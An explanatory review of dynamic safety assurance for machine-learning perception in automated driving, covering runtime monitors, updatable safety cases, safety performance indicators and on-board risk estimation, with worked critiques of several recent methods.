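# Dynamic safety assurance of machine-learning components in automated driving: what has been proposed and what remains unvalidated

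## What has to be assured while a car is driving itself

An automated vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes with no person supervising it. Engineers call the hardware and software that do this the automated driving system, or ADS. The United Nations' new regulation on automated driving defines an ADS similarly, as "the collective hardware and software capable of continuously performing the entire Dynamic Driving Task", according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's guide to the regulation. That task does not include choosing the destination or the route.

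Makers design each ADS to work only within an operational design domain (ODD), meaning a specified set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions. The draft UN rule emphasizes defining this domain, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Sidley.

Before release, the maker has to give reasons to believe the system is safe inside its operational design domain (ODD). It usually does this with a safety case, which *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes as evidence plus a clear and defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. If the context changes, the argument may stop applying, and traffic changes all the time. Dynamic safety assurance means checking during operation that the grounds for calling a system safe still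 hold, and acting, or revising the argument, when they do not.

### From the camera to the brakes

A car is driving itself through a town at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead. The car's camera records the street at 30 frames a second. Software cleans up and resizes each frame, then passes it to a detector. The detector is a neural network trained on labelled photographs to draw a box around each object and give it a class, such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score. Tracking software combines the boxes with data from other sensors, such as radar, into a list of objects with their positions and speeds. A prediction module estimates where each object is heading, a planner picks a path and speed for the car, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking commands.

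Liu, Wang and Zhao (2023), in *COLA*, divide the reaction time of such a pipeline into the wait for the next sensor frame, the running time of the modules, and the delays when one frame queues behind earlier work. They measured the computing delay of Baidu's Apollo driving software at 73.73 milliseconds on average and 203.16 at worst. At 50 km/h, the car travels about 1 metre during the average delay and 2.8 metres during the worst. Camera detections may be delayed further because Apollo fuses its sensor data at the 10 Hz rate of the lidar (a laser range sensor), so the detection of a pedestrian seen only by the camera may have to wait for the next cycle. These distances also assume that the detector finds the pedestrian in the first frame that shows her, though it may need several frames.

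Any stage of this chain can be hand-written code or a learned model. In the example, the detector is learned, and the planner may be too. A learned planner is a machine-learning model that chooses the vehicle's path or controls. It can be a separate model or part of an end-to-end model, which is a single network that turns camera images into driving commands. An end-to-end model does not have to produce an explicit intermediate output such as "pedestrian, 20 metres", so there is less to check.

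Suppose the detector misses the pedestrian. In a test, someone has already labelled the image with the correct answer, called the ground truth, so the tester can find the miss by comparing the detector's output with the label. Images captured on the road have no labels while the car is driving, so an output with no box looks the same whether the street is empty or the detector has failed.

A runtime monitor is a component that judges, during driving, whether to trust another component's input, internal state or output. Most of the technical difficulty in this field arises because the monitor has to work from indirect signs, such as a radar return with no matching bounding box, a pedestrian detected two frames ago but not now, or an image unlike anything in the training set.

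### What the argument contains before release

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that covers one learned component. Its six stages are setting the scope, deriving requirements for the model, assembling the data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces documents and test results, which the developer inserts into a template argument for that stage.

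Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, applied the whole method to a pedestrian detector and published the complete safety case. SMIRK is an emergency-braking function that helps a human driver and exists only in a simulator. When the radar reports an object less than 4 seconds from collision, the software sends the latest camera image to the detector. If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes.

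The argument starts from two hazards: the system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake because it mistakes a traffic cone for one. From these, the developers derived numerical requirements. Within 50 metres, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images, and it must process at least ten images a second, so braking doesn't depend on any single image. A further requirement covers runs of five consecutive images. In 99% of these runs, the detector may miss each pedestrian within 80 metres at most once. This target is harder to meet. If misses occurred at random at a rate of 7%, about 4% of runs would contain two or more, compared with the allowed 1%. Misses also aren't random, since whatever hides a person in one frame, such as glare or a dark coat, tends to hide her in the next.

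The team generated 4,928 simulated scenes from eight human figures. It used different figures for development, internal testing and final verification, so that the detector could not pass by recognising a figure from its training data. The work produced 34 pieces of safety evidence, covering an operational design domain (ODD) of a single-lane rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

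In their hazard analysis, Borg and colleagues rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable because the driver can still brake. An ADS has no such driver, so the same detector with the same test results would need a different and tougher argument. A safety case for a driver aid therefore does not carry over to a car that drives itself.

In the deployment stage of AMLAS, the developer records the assumptions behind the earlier evidence, such as the type of camera, the computing hardware and the expected mix of inputs, and must show that somebody will notice when one of them fails. Paterson and colleagues ask for "online" monitoring of the component in use and "offline" monitoring of wider changes that might make the requirements out of date. They list as an open question how to build monitors that keep the requirements and the evidence valid through the system's life.

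### Why it stays incomplete

More testing would help, but it would not close the gap. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, trace the problem to how these models are built. Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, so example images replace a specification. The resulting network is a black box that a reviewer cannot read line by line, and there are far too many possible images to test them all.

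Performance suffers most in rare conditions, and an average can hide this. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, ran a current object detector over the validation images of BDD100K, a large public set of driving scenes, and counted how many of the labelled people it found. Overall it found 65% of nearly 25,000. Their estimate was also 65% for clear days, but 58% for rainy nights and 25% for fog at dawn or dusk. (These figures count every labelled person in every image, so they do not mean that a car would overlook a third of the pedestrians in its path.) The fog estimate rests on 22 people, of whom the detector found five. An exact 95% interval around five in 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, and it would be wider if several of the 22 stood in the same picture. So the detector does look worse in fog, but nobody can tell from this data how much worse.

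The detector's confidence score is a poor guide to whether it is right. Ferreira and colleagues explain that networks can be wrong with high confidence because the usual final step (softmax) only rescales the outputs so that they add up to one, and does not measure the chance of error.

Conditions also change after release, so a model may receive inputs that differ from its training data, such as a dog when its list of classes has no dogs, people in winter coats when it was trained in summer, or images from a camera that has developed faulty pixels. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to flag such inputs, though Ferreira and colleagues warn that unfamiliar images can be safe and familiar ones dangerous.

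The software also changes. When a maker retrains the detector to cope better with fog, the result is a new model that the old tests did not cover. Even an unchanged model may need to be verified again when it is moved onto the car's computer. In the York group's worked example, a stop-sign detector, the lighter software library on board stores the network's weights at lower precision, so the developers have to repeat the verification on the target hardware. Paterson and colleagues also apply the deployment stage to every later update.

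### Three timescales

Let fog come down on the example car. Three quite different things could count as dynamic assurance, and they run on different clocks.

The fastest safety check assesses the car's planned manoeuvre within milliseconds. For example, if the planner's output is to continue at 50 km/h but the radar detects a solid object 15 metres ahead that the detector has missed, the check overrides the plan and brakes. Designers pair a learned component with a monitor they can verify because learned components have rare faults that testing does not remove. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) belongs to this tradition.

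Over seconds or minutes, the car can estimate its risk and restrict its own operation, even when no pedestrian is in view. For example, if fog reduces visibility and the detector has performed poorly in fog, or there is little data on how it performs there, the car can slow to 30 km/h or stay out of the next stretch of road.

Revising the safety case takes days or months and concerns the whole fleet. For example, engineers may learn that their cars miss more pedestrians in fog than the case assumed. They can then withdraw the affected claim, remove fog from the operational design domain (ODD), or retrain the detector and make a new safety argument for it. Safety performance indicators often link data from the road to the safety case. Each indicator is a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a particular claim.

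The literature uses "runtime" for several different activities. Bansal and colleagues call their fast override "runtime assurance". Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, also use the word, but their method updates the degree of confidence in a claim and does not control the car. Confidence rises slowly while the indicators stay within bounds and drops promptly when one does not. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) helpfully separates design time, runtime and "evolution time", but its runtime phase could still include both the emergency override and the decision to slow down in fog.

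The distinction matters when reading results, because a safety case that updates itself every evening cannot stop the car from hitting a pedestrian 15 metres away, and an override that stops the car in time may not reveal that a detector has got worse since the last update.

### Four questions for every proposal

Whether a monitor detects the problem depends on what counts as the problem. A monitor may flag a strange image, a wrong output or a dangerous situation, and these overlap only partly. Failing to detect a pedestrian is always an error, but it can be fatal if the person is on the kerb and has no consequence if they are on a distant pavement. Ferreira and colleagues review work which found that errors in obstacle detection threatened safety only at certain speeds and distances.

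A monitor has to detect a problem in time for the car to respond. Liu and colleagues tested how much delay the system could tolerate by delaying the control command in test scenarios until the car crashed. When the car was following another at 20 km/h, 10 metres behind, the system could tolerate 622 milliseconds. When the car was travelling at 25 km/h and a hazard emerged from behind parked vehicles 3.9 metres ahead, it could tolerate about 160. Apollo's average delay is within that limit but its worst-case delay is not, so a monitor that adds computing time could itself cause the crash.

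Learned planners are also sensitive to delay, and no single deadline suits every car and street. In the simulations of *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the models completed at least 91% of routes with up to 100 milliseconds of added delay, but at most 8.35% with 200 milliseconds. *SWIFT* (2026) reports a more gradual decline for another driving model, whose driving score fell from about 76 at 100 milliseconds to 50 at 500 and 11 at 1,000. A longer delay in that set-up also meant fewer decisions per second, so the result combines two effects.

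The car's response must be safe. Braking hard for an object that isn't there can cause a rear-end collision, which Borg and colleagues judged could be fatal. The standard fallback is a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a stable stop, for example by pulling over. But the car needs perception to pull over, and if fog made the detector fail, that fog is still there.

Assurance has to account for how much useful driving a monitor prevents. A monitor that stopped the car for every object would miss nothing but make the car useless. Ferreira and colleagues make this point about emergency braking based on simple laser readings, which cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving car. Papers can easily leave out this loss, but a detection rate reported without it is not very informative, because anyone can raise the rate by lowering the alarm threshold.

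### Kinds of evidence

Answers to these questions take seven forms, ordered roughly from analysis on paper to driving on the road. The order is not a ranking, because a proof can cover situations that a fleet will not encounter for years, yet miss situations that the fleet encounters but nobody anticipated.

- An argument can show how a method is meant to deal with the hazards its authors thought of, and where its reasoning has holes.
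- A worked illustration, like the York group's stop-sign detector, can show that people are able to apply the method to a concrete case, often with made-up numbers.
- A proof can show that a property holds whenever its assumptions hold, though not how often real traffic satisfies them.
- Labelled data can show how often a detector or monitor errs on recorded images, where no decision of the car changes what comes next.
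- Simulation can show, in a closed-loop test where the system's decisions do change what comes next, whether an alarm leads to an avoided crash in the simulator's version of the world.
- A real vehicle can show whether the method survives actual sensors, computers and brakes, or, in shadow mode (running and recording without control of the car), what it would have flagged in traffic.
- Deployment can show what happened to real people on real roads, but seldom which component deserves the credit or the blame.

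## Safety cases that change as driving data arrive

When the maker of the example car learns that its fleet misses more pedestrians in fog than the safety case assumed, someone has to find every claim that relies on the old figure and decide whether the cars may keep driving in fog. In *Safety Case Maintenance*, Cârlan, Gallina and Soima (2021) reviewed the published methods for keeping safety cases up to date and observed that companies still did this work by hand, which made it expensive and prone to error.

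A dynamic safety case is an attempt to make updating the safety argument routine. Engineers link each claim to the road measurements that bear on it, so that they can trace an unfavorable result to the claims it undermines. In more ambitious versions, software also recalculates how much confidence each claim deserves.

### From aviation to cars

Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) proposed the idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*, using an example from aviation. They wanted safety management to be proactive, and sketched principles and a lifecycle for it. In Herd and Heinemann's summary of the framework, engineers identify where the argument is uncertain, analyse operational data, and update both their confidence in the claims and the reasoning behind them.

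Updating a safety case as driving data arrive conflicts with an older view of what a safety case is for. *Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the conventional case as establishing enough confidence to approve a system for service, after which engineers should not update it often. On that view, an argument that needs changing after the system enters service was invalid to begin with. This is hard to defend for a pedestrian detector, because nobody could have tested it on every street where it will be used. The older view still has some merit, because a manufacturer that lowers its claimed safety figure whenever its fleet falls short can never be wrong. The acceptable level of risk therefore has to stay fixed while the estimate of the actual risk changes.

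*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) applies the principle quantitatively. It attaches measurements to both the written argument and the system's safety architecture, meaning the safeguards that stand between a hazard and an accident. Engineers use counts from operation to update the probabilities they initially assumed, then recalculate the risk using the architecture. For example, if they assumed that an emergency brake fails once in 1,000 demands and the data indicate three in 1,000, the estimated accident rate triples for any hazard with no other safeguard behind the brake. The paper also defines consistency between the measurements and the argument. The paper's own example is again from aviation and uses illustrative numbers, and its software implementation is preliminary.

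### Choosing what to measure

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, propose deriving monitors from the safety case. Engineers often choose them by judgement or because the data happen to be available. In the proposed method, engineers go through the finished case element by element and ask what foreseeable event during operation would defeat each one. They record each answer as a counter-argument, along with the evidence that would support it. For each piece of evidence, they specify what to monitor, how to judge the data, and what level triggers a response.

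Hawkins and Ryan Conmy illustrate this with the object detector of an automated vehicle. The safety case includes a claim that the detector meets a safety requirement, supported by tests on a platform that represents the real vehicle. One counter-argument is that the detector performs worse on the road than the requirement allows, so the operator should monitor the number of missed detections across the fleet. Another is that someone has changed the vehicle since the tests, which a vehicle change report would show. Monitoring can therefore include office procedures as well as vehicle sensors. The remaining counter-arguments cover bug reports, updates to the detection software, and driving conditions that differ from those the developers predicted.

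This approach gives every monitor a stated reason and lets a reviewer look for claims that have no monitor. But engineers can only write down the counter-arguments they think of, so if they never consider fog, for example, there will be no monitor for it.

Counting missed detections is also hard, because a car on the road has no ground truth to check its detections against. In *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) give the example of a pedestrian on a crosswalk. The safety engineers want to monitor the probability of a missed detection, but the car can't measure this while driving, so the specialists who built the detector have to suggest substitutes. These include disagreement among several networks given the same image, and conditions that affect perception, such as weather,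 time of day and speed. A substitute is useful only if someone has shown, using labelled data, that it correlates with the real miss rate. Alternatively, the maker can record drives and pay people to label a sample, which gives real counts of misses, but only after the drives are over.

### Leading and lagging indicators

The safety performance indicators (SPIs) that link road data to a safety case come from UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products. In *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024), Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues examined the standard to work out what makers are claiming when they use SPIs. Several of the authors work for companies in the Volkswagen group.

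UL 4600 distinguishes two kinds of SPI. A lagging indicator counts crashes and other incidents that have already happened. A leading indicator tracks signs of trouble, such as unexpected fail-safe activations, before a severe loss occurs. For the car in fog, the number of pedestrians struck would be a lagging indicator, and the number of times the radar check had to brake because the detector had reported nothing would be a leading one.

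UL 4600 does not allow a maker to rely on lagging indicators alone, which is sensible when the lagging data are injuries. But a leading indicator is only a guess about future harm until someone checks it against what happened. The standard therefore strongly recommends comparing the risk predicted from leading indicators with the results later recorded by lagging indicators, and recalibrating. Serious crashes are rare per mile, so this comparison needs a very large amount of driving.

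Ratiu and colleagues point out that a breached SPI threshold means the claim is false, but an intact threshold does not mean it is true, because the indicator may miss some of the ways the claim can fail.

An SPI breach is weaker evidence of a problem when it rests on little data. For example, Borg and colleagues require their emergency-braking detector to miss a pedestrian in at most 7% of images. Suppose its true miss rate is exactly 7%, and an SPI requires fewer than ten misses in each batch of 100 images. If misses are independent, about one batch in six will breach the SPI even though the detector meets its requirement. Larger batches would produce fewer false alarms but take longer to reveal a real decline.

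As Ratiu and colleagues reconstruct it, the general argument for SPIs is that the maker has defined enough indicators, collects and analyses breaches in time, and responds well enough to prevent losses. The response can range from driving more slowly to closing off an area or grounding the whole fleet. Ratiu and colleagues then raise eleven objections to this argument. For instance, a leading indicator may not give engineers enough time to respond, they may not find the cause of a breach, and restricting the cars may not prevent a loss.

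To find out whether these objections hold in practice, they propose "meta-SPIs", which are indicators that check the other indicators. One detects losses that occur without a breach of any SPI lower in the safety case. Another detects a breach high in the case with no breach below it, as when cars keep coming too close to pedestrians while every measure of the detector looks normal. In both cases, the engineers learn that they need more low-level indicators. But they learn this from the failure that those indicators should have predicted, so a meta-SPI mostly improves the warning before the next failure.

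### Putting a number on confidence

In a qualitative safety case, a breached SPI either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged. Herd and Heinemann, at the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, wanted the effect to be more gradual. Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones as part of a driving function that recognises motorway construction sites.

They use Subjective Logic, a form of probability calculus in which an "opinion" about a claim has three parts: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The three always add up to one. From r observations that support the claim and s that count against it, the formulas are:

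b = r / (r + s + W)

d = s / (r + s + W)

u = W / (r + s + W)

Here b is belief, d is disbelief and u is uncertainty. The constant W, set to 2, controls how quickly uncertainty shrinks. The opinion is all uncertainty before any observations and contains almost none after thousands. To get a single expected probability, Herd and Heinemann add half the uncertainty to the belief, which gives (r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

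In tests before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The formulas turn this into a belief of 0.956 with almost no uncertainty, only because the test set is large. They cannot account for differences between the test images and the road, so Herd and Heinemann add some uncertainty by hand. The amount they add strongly affects how much new observations count. An uncertainty of 0.1 would make the whole test count for as much as 18 observations, because 2 / (18 + 2) = 0.1, and ten new observations from the road would then weigh more than half as much as the test.

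While the car drives, a monitor calculates, for each camera frame, the share of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. A frame counts as a violation if that share is half or more. Ten frames make a window, and the same formulas convert each window into an opinion.

| Evidence | r | s | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release (cones) | 2,334 | 106 | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
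| Ten frames, no violations | 10 | 0 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.167 |
| Ten frames, three violations | 7 | 3 | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.167 |

The software then updates the claim in two steps. It first pools the window with the earlier evidence, an operation called cumulative fusion. It then uses the window's disbelief to challenge the claim, which moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief and leaves the uncertainty unchanged. The new opinion is ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω_c ⊕ ω_SPI), where ω_c is the opinion about the claim, ω_SPI is the opinion from the window, ⊕ is the pooling, ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ is the challenge.

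After a window with no violations, the disbelief is zero, so the challenge has no effect and belief in the claim rises slightly. A window with three violations gives the challenge a strength of 0.25.

### Why the rule is not Bayesian

An ordinary Bayesian update would stop after pooling the data, which here means adding up the counts. Without the uncertainty added by hand, a window with no violations would raise belief in the claim from 0.9558 to 0.9560. A window with three violations, in which the detector missed at least half the cones in three frames out of ten, would lower it only to 0.9547, because the large test before release outweighs the new data. The uncertainty in the score would shrink even then, since violations also count as data.

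Herd and Heinemann consider this wrong for safety because they think a violation calls for prompt action, whereas a lack of violations is weak evidence that should build up slowly. The challenge step applies the prompt penalty, whose size they describe only as proportional to the window's disbelief. If the step moved exactly a quarter of the belief, the claim would drop from 0.955 to about 0.72 after one window.

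The drawback is that the score no longer estimates how often the detector fails. If a detector produced bad frames at a steady, acceptable rate, its score would still fall after each one and recover in between, so the reading on any given day would depend on how recently the last bad frame occurred. The score can still serve as an alarm, but it should not be used as a failure probability in a risk calculation like Denney and Pai's.

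One could instead keep a Bayesian estimate and set a separate alarm on the raw violations. Herd and Heinemann combine the two so that each claim in the safety case shows the effect of the violations and auditors can trace it. They also suggest acting only on drops that persist, so that the system does not swing back and forth, but this makes the rule somewhat slower to respond, and it was designed to respond promptly.

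The method was tried in CARLA, a driving simulator. In one scenario, the detector got several cones wrong, probably because the cones hid one another, and belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. Belief rose during a stretch without violations, and some uncertainty remained in a short night drive because there was little data. The rule does what its designers intended, but most of these results follow from the formulas, so the simulation is closer to a worked illustration than to a test.

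The method would be difficult to use on a real road. To calculate the share of missed cones, the monitor needs the true number of cones, which the simulator supplies in this experiment. On the road, engineers would need a substitute, such as a comparison with lidar, and the count would leave out any cone that both sensors missed.

Herd and Heinemann set the threshold at one half and acknowledge that real applications may need extensive tuning. With this setting, confidence can rise even when the detector gets worse. Suppose a camera fault makes the detector miss 40% of the cones in every frame. Its recall falls from 96% to 60%, but no frame reaches the threshold, so each window adds ten successes and belief in the claim increases. Frames without any cones also count as successes, so a long drive on an empty motorway increases confidence in the cone detector. Ratiu and colleagues' warning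 that an intact threshold does not make a claim true applies fully here, because the method treats intact thresholds as supporting evidence.

The pooling step is also questionable. It combines cone counts from the tests before release with frame counts from the windows, so one frame weighs as much as one cone. The method also assumes that successive windows are independent. The windows do not overlap, but a dirty lens or low sun can affect hundreds of them in a row, and treating these as separate evidence makes the uncertainty shrink too fast. Herd and Heinemann plan to model this correlation.

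### Separating the evidence by weather

An average can hide poor results in rare conditions. *CUBICS*, by Herd and colleagues at the same institute, addresses this by dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into situations, such as "rain at night", and keeping a separate opinion for each. It updates these opinions by ordinary Bayesian counting, without the quick penalty that the cone method applies.

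On the BDD100K images, the pooled recall for people is 0.653, with an uncertainty of about 0.0001. For fog at dawn or dusk, with only five hits in 22, the uncertainty is 0.083, several hundred times larger. The estimated recall there is 0.25 rather than the raw 0.23 because the formula in effect adds one hit and one miss. With so few observations, the starting assumption still affects the result, and Herd and colleagues get estimates from 0.22 to 0.28 depending on whether they start with a pessimistic or an optimistic one. For clear days, the same change of assumption makes no visible difference.

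If recall is low and the uncertainty is small, engineers need to improve the detector. If the uncertainty is large, they need more data, and the maker can keep its cars out of those conditions until they have it. Fog at dawn or dusk has both low recall and large uncertainty, and Herd and colleagues suggest either restricting deployment in those conditions or prioritizing them for data collection and testing.

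A car may also be unsure what the weather is, so CUBICS divides each observation among the situations it might belong to. If the car is 80% sure the weather is clear and 20% sure it is foggy, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a miss to the clear-weather record and 0.2 to the fog record. CUBICS then combines the records into an overall figure, weighting each situation by how often it occurs.

None of the reported experiments really tests this division. In a synthetic study with 5,000 driving cycles and eight situations, CUBICS recovered the failure rates built into the data, but the simulated car was always told which situation it was in. With BDD100K, the weather comes from labels supplied with the images.

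Herd and colleagues tested the effect of recording the weather wrongly by moving between 0% and 50% of the clear-day evidence into the records for snowy nights and foggy dawns. The estimates for bad weather rose towards the clear-day figure, and the fog estimate was affected most because its record was so small. They report that the ranking of the situations by risk stayed the same.

The paper's clear-day record contains 4,242 people. If 1% of them were wrongly assigned to the fog record, that would add about 42 observations to the existing 22 and raise the estimated recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51. Clear days are so common that even a good weather classifier could produce an error of this size. The error is dangerous because it makes fog look safer than it is.

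Under Herd and colleagues' formula, uncertainty falls as more evidence goes into the wrong record, although they write that it rises and so protects against overconfidence. The formula is W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations, so any added observation reduces uncertainty, whether or not it belongs in that record. In the 1% example, uncertainty falls from 0.083 to 0.030. An engineer looking at the fog record would therefore overestimate both the detector's performance and the strength of the evidence.

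CUBICS also responds slowly when a detector gets worse, because it never discounts old observations. If a fault cut recall on clear days from 0.65 to 0.40, the estimate would still be about 0.63 after 400 more people. The prompt penalty in the cone method is meant for this kind of change, but neither paper combines it with separate records for each kind of weather.

Defining situations in more detail would require far more data. Ten features of the road and weather with three values each give 59,049 combinations, more than twice the number of people in the whole validation set. Most combinations would contain no people, so their estimates would repeat the starting assumption. Even within one situation, failures may cluster in ways the labels do not show, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Herd and colleagues intend the method partly for data from shadow mode, where someone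 or something would still have to identify the pedestrians the detector missed.

### Finding what a software change invalidates

Suppose the manufacturer retrains its detector to cope with fog. The safety case may contain hundreds of items of evidence, some of which, such as brake tests, do not concern the detector. Several groups have built software to find the items affected by the change.

In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) tag each item of evidence in the safety case for a factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking and, where possible, add a formula that a computer can evaluate. For example, the safety case treats a false alarm as a nuisance but not a danger because it assumes that any vehicle behind keeps enough distance to stop; if that assumption fails, false alarms become a safety problem. The assumption's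 tags include "braking distance", so if the factory brings in heavier vehicles that take longer to stop, an engineer can search for that tag and use the software to check whether the assumption still holds.

If every item remains valid, the engineers only have to change the stored parameters. If some items fail, they can try to make them valid again, perhaps by collecting more data. If the structure of the argument no longer fits, people may have to rewrite it. Cheng and colleagues also advise repeating some tests even when the software finds nothing wrong, because the original argument may have gaps.

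Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*, went further and had the software rerun the tests. Their case covers an automated valet parking system, which takes over a car at a drop-off zone and parks it. The main requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving.

In one approach, the safety argument is a set of logical rules in which a claim holds if its sub-claims hold, and the lowest-level claims call testing or verification programs. When a requirement changes, the software immediately reruns the steps that use it directly, such as checking the requirement and translating it into a formal language. Later steps, such as the safety analysis of the detector, may need to run again only if the direct steps produce a different result. This saves a lot of computation when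 the skipped steps involve long simulations.

People still have to write and check the rules, which Sorokin and colleagues found manageable for simple arguments but expect to be harder for complete ones. The software also accepts test results without checking them, so it will accept a claim even if the simulation program overlooked a dangerous scenario. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a related tool that rewrites parts of the argument whenever a verification program returns new results. The paper implements only the part for use before deployment, with a nuclear inspection robot as the example, and the results of the second verification program are linked by hand.

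Cârlan and colleagues found that the tracing methods they reviewed flagged more elements as affected by a change than actually were. Flagging too many is safer than missing some, but engineers have to check each false flag, which is work these tools are meant to reduce.

After retraining, the counts already collected on the road describe a detector that is no longer in use, and tracing can't solve this problem. Under UL 4600, as Ratiu and colleagues explain, makers have to record which version of a component produced the data for each SPI. A maker could argue that the new detector is similar enough for some of the old counts to still apply, but would have to justify that. If it retrains every month, evidence about rare conditions such as fog at dawn may never build up for any single version.

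### Use outside the laboratory

Reviews and recent work suggest that practice is well behind the proposals. Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge (2023) argued in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems* that the standard notations for safety cases could not properly represent dynamic ones, and that no existing design technique seemed suitable for automated driving. Their position paper proposes a research programme and has no results. Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) studied robots that work alongside people in *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, and wrote that practical applications of dynamic safety cases "remain scarce".

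Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in dynamic assurance cases*, notes that little is known about how widely practitioners have adopted methods for assessing confidence. He criticises numerical methods as subjective, hard to interpret and more precise than the evidence allows. He proposes to express confidence in phrases such as "very high belief", with formal rules for combining them. This avoids the false precision of a belief of 0.9558, but someone must still judge which phrase applies, and a fleet operator would still have to decide which phrase should lead it to stop the cars.

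Herd and Heinemann suggest that fleet operators could use their scores to adjust the driving software, exclude certain scenarios or bring in human supervision, and could escalate the matter when disbelief passes a set level. They tested none of these responses. CUBICS also goes no further than producing an estimate. Neither paper shows that a changed score led anyone to revise or suspend a claim, or that it prevented a crash. The tracing tools have been applied only to a parking system and a factory vehicle.

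Operators may still withdraw a claim or restrict their cars in response to such data. Schubert and colleagues mention that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, has a "robot monitor" that assesses each vehicle's overall health, and that Waymo applies comparable principles. They assume that these companies follow defined processes for choosing their indicators, but they know of no company that has made its process public.

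## Estimating risk on board from conditions and component health

Revising a safety case takes too long to help a car that has just driven into fog. Several groups have proposed on-board software that sets the car's maximum speed based on the weather, the state of its sensors and signs that a learned model has become unreliable.

### Replacing worst-case limits

Without software that estimates risk during driving, designers have to set limits in advance for the worst conditions they expect, so the car drives too slowly in good conditions. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative developed at the Fraunhofer institute IESE. One part of the software assesses the car's current capabilities, such as sensor range. Another assesses how dangerous the situation is, because a shorter sensor range matters more beside a busy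 pavement than on an empty road. A third part uses both results to adjust limits such as the top speed or the following distance.

The main aim is better performance, because the car could keep driving in situations where a worst-case rule would stop it. But a wrong risk estimate could remove a safety margin that the fixed rule provided. Schneider and colleagues therefore keep a simple, conventionally engineered safeguard underneath, and they leave open whether AI-based risk models can be made as dependable as ordinary safety software. They describe dynamic risk management as a vision and write that work on integrating it is "still just at the beginning".

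The institute has worked for more than ten years on one part of it, conditional safety certificates (ConSerts). A ConSert lists several safety guarantees for a component or vehicle, each with the demands that its surroundings must meet. Safety experts check the argument for every guarantee before release. During operation, the software only checks which demands are met, using simple true-or-false logic.

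Schneider and colleagues illustrate this with a tractor pulling a baler that controls the tractor's speed and steering. The baler's maker does not know which tractor a farmer will use, so it cannot rule out unwanted acceleration by the tractor. The maker writes the missing assurances into the baler's ConSert as demands. When the farmer connects the machines, the tractor and any added sensors report the guarantees they can meet, and the baler uses these to set a maximum speed.

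For the car in fog, a camera system might guarantee (with invented figures) that it detects pedestrians at 50 metres if visibility exceeds 200 metres, and at 20 metres if visibility exceeds 60 metres. A small measurement error near 200 metres can change which guarantee applies. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) criticises ConSerts for relying on such yes-or-no conditions. A ConSert also needs no probabilities on board, so any estimate of how often the camera fails has to be in the argument that the experts checked.

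### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network can combine uncertain evidence. It consists of variables joined by arrows, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of its direct causes. When the car observes some of the variables, the software updates the probabilities of the others.

Fraunhofer IESE uses such networks in SINADRA, a proof-of-concept framework that accounts for road layout, lighting and weather. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) designed a network for the object detector of a valet parking system. They start from a hazard, such as hitting a pedestrian, and trace its causes back to measurable conditions, such as fog, lighting and speed. The network combines these conditions with uncertainty about the data and the model, and returns a safety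 estimate with a variance.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also use simulation runs to refine the limits of the operational design domain (ODD) automatically, and their published example shows why someone has to check the result. For a car travelling faster than 57 km/h in heavy rain, one pair of rules puts the car inside the ODD when visibility is 2,615 metres or less, and outside it when visibility is better. Either the simulator's fog scale is the reverse of the one in their definitions, or the learning algorithm has fitted noise.

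### A network worked by hand

The numbers in this example are invented. The car is known to be in fog, and there is a 10% chance that its camera lens is dirty. In fog, the detector has a 20% chance of being impaired if the lens is clean and a 60% chance if it is dirty. A runtime monitor raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the detector is impaired and in 10% of cases where it is not.

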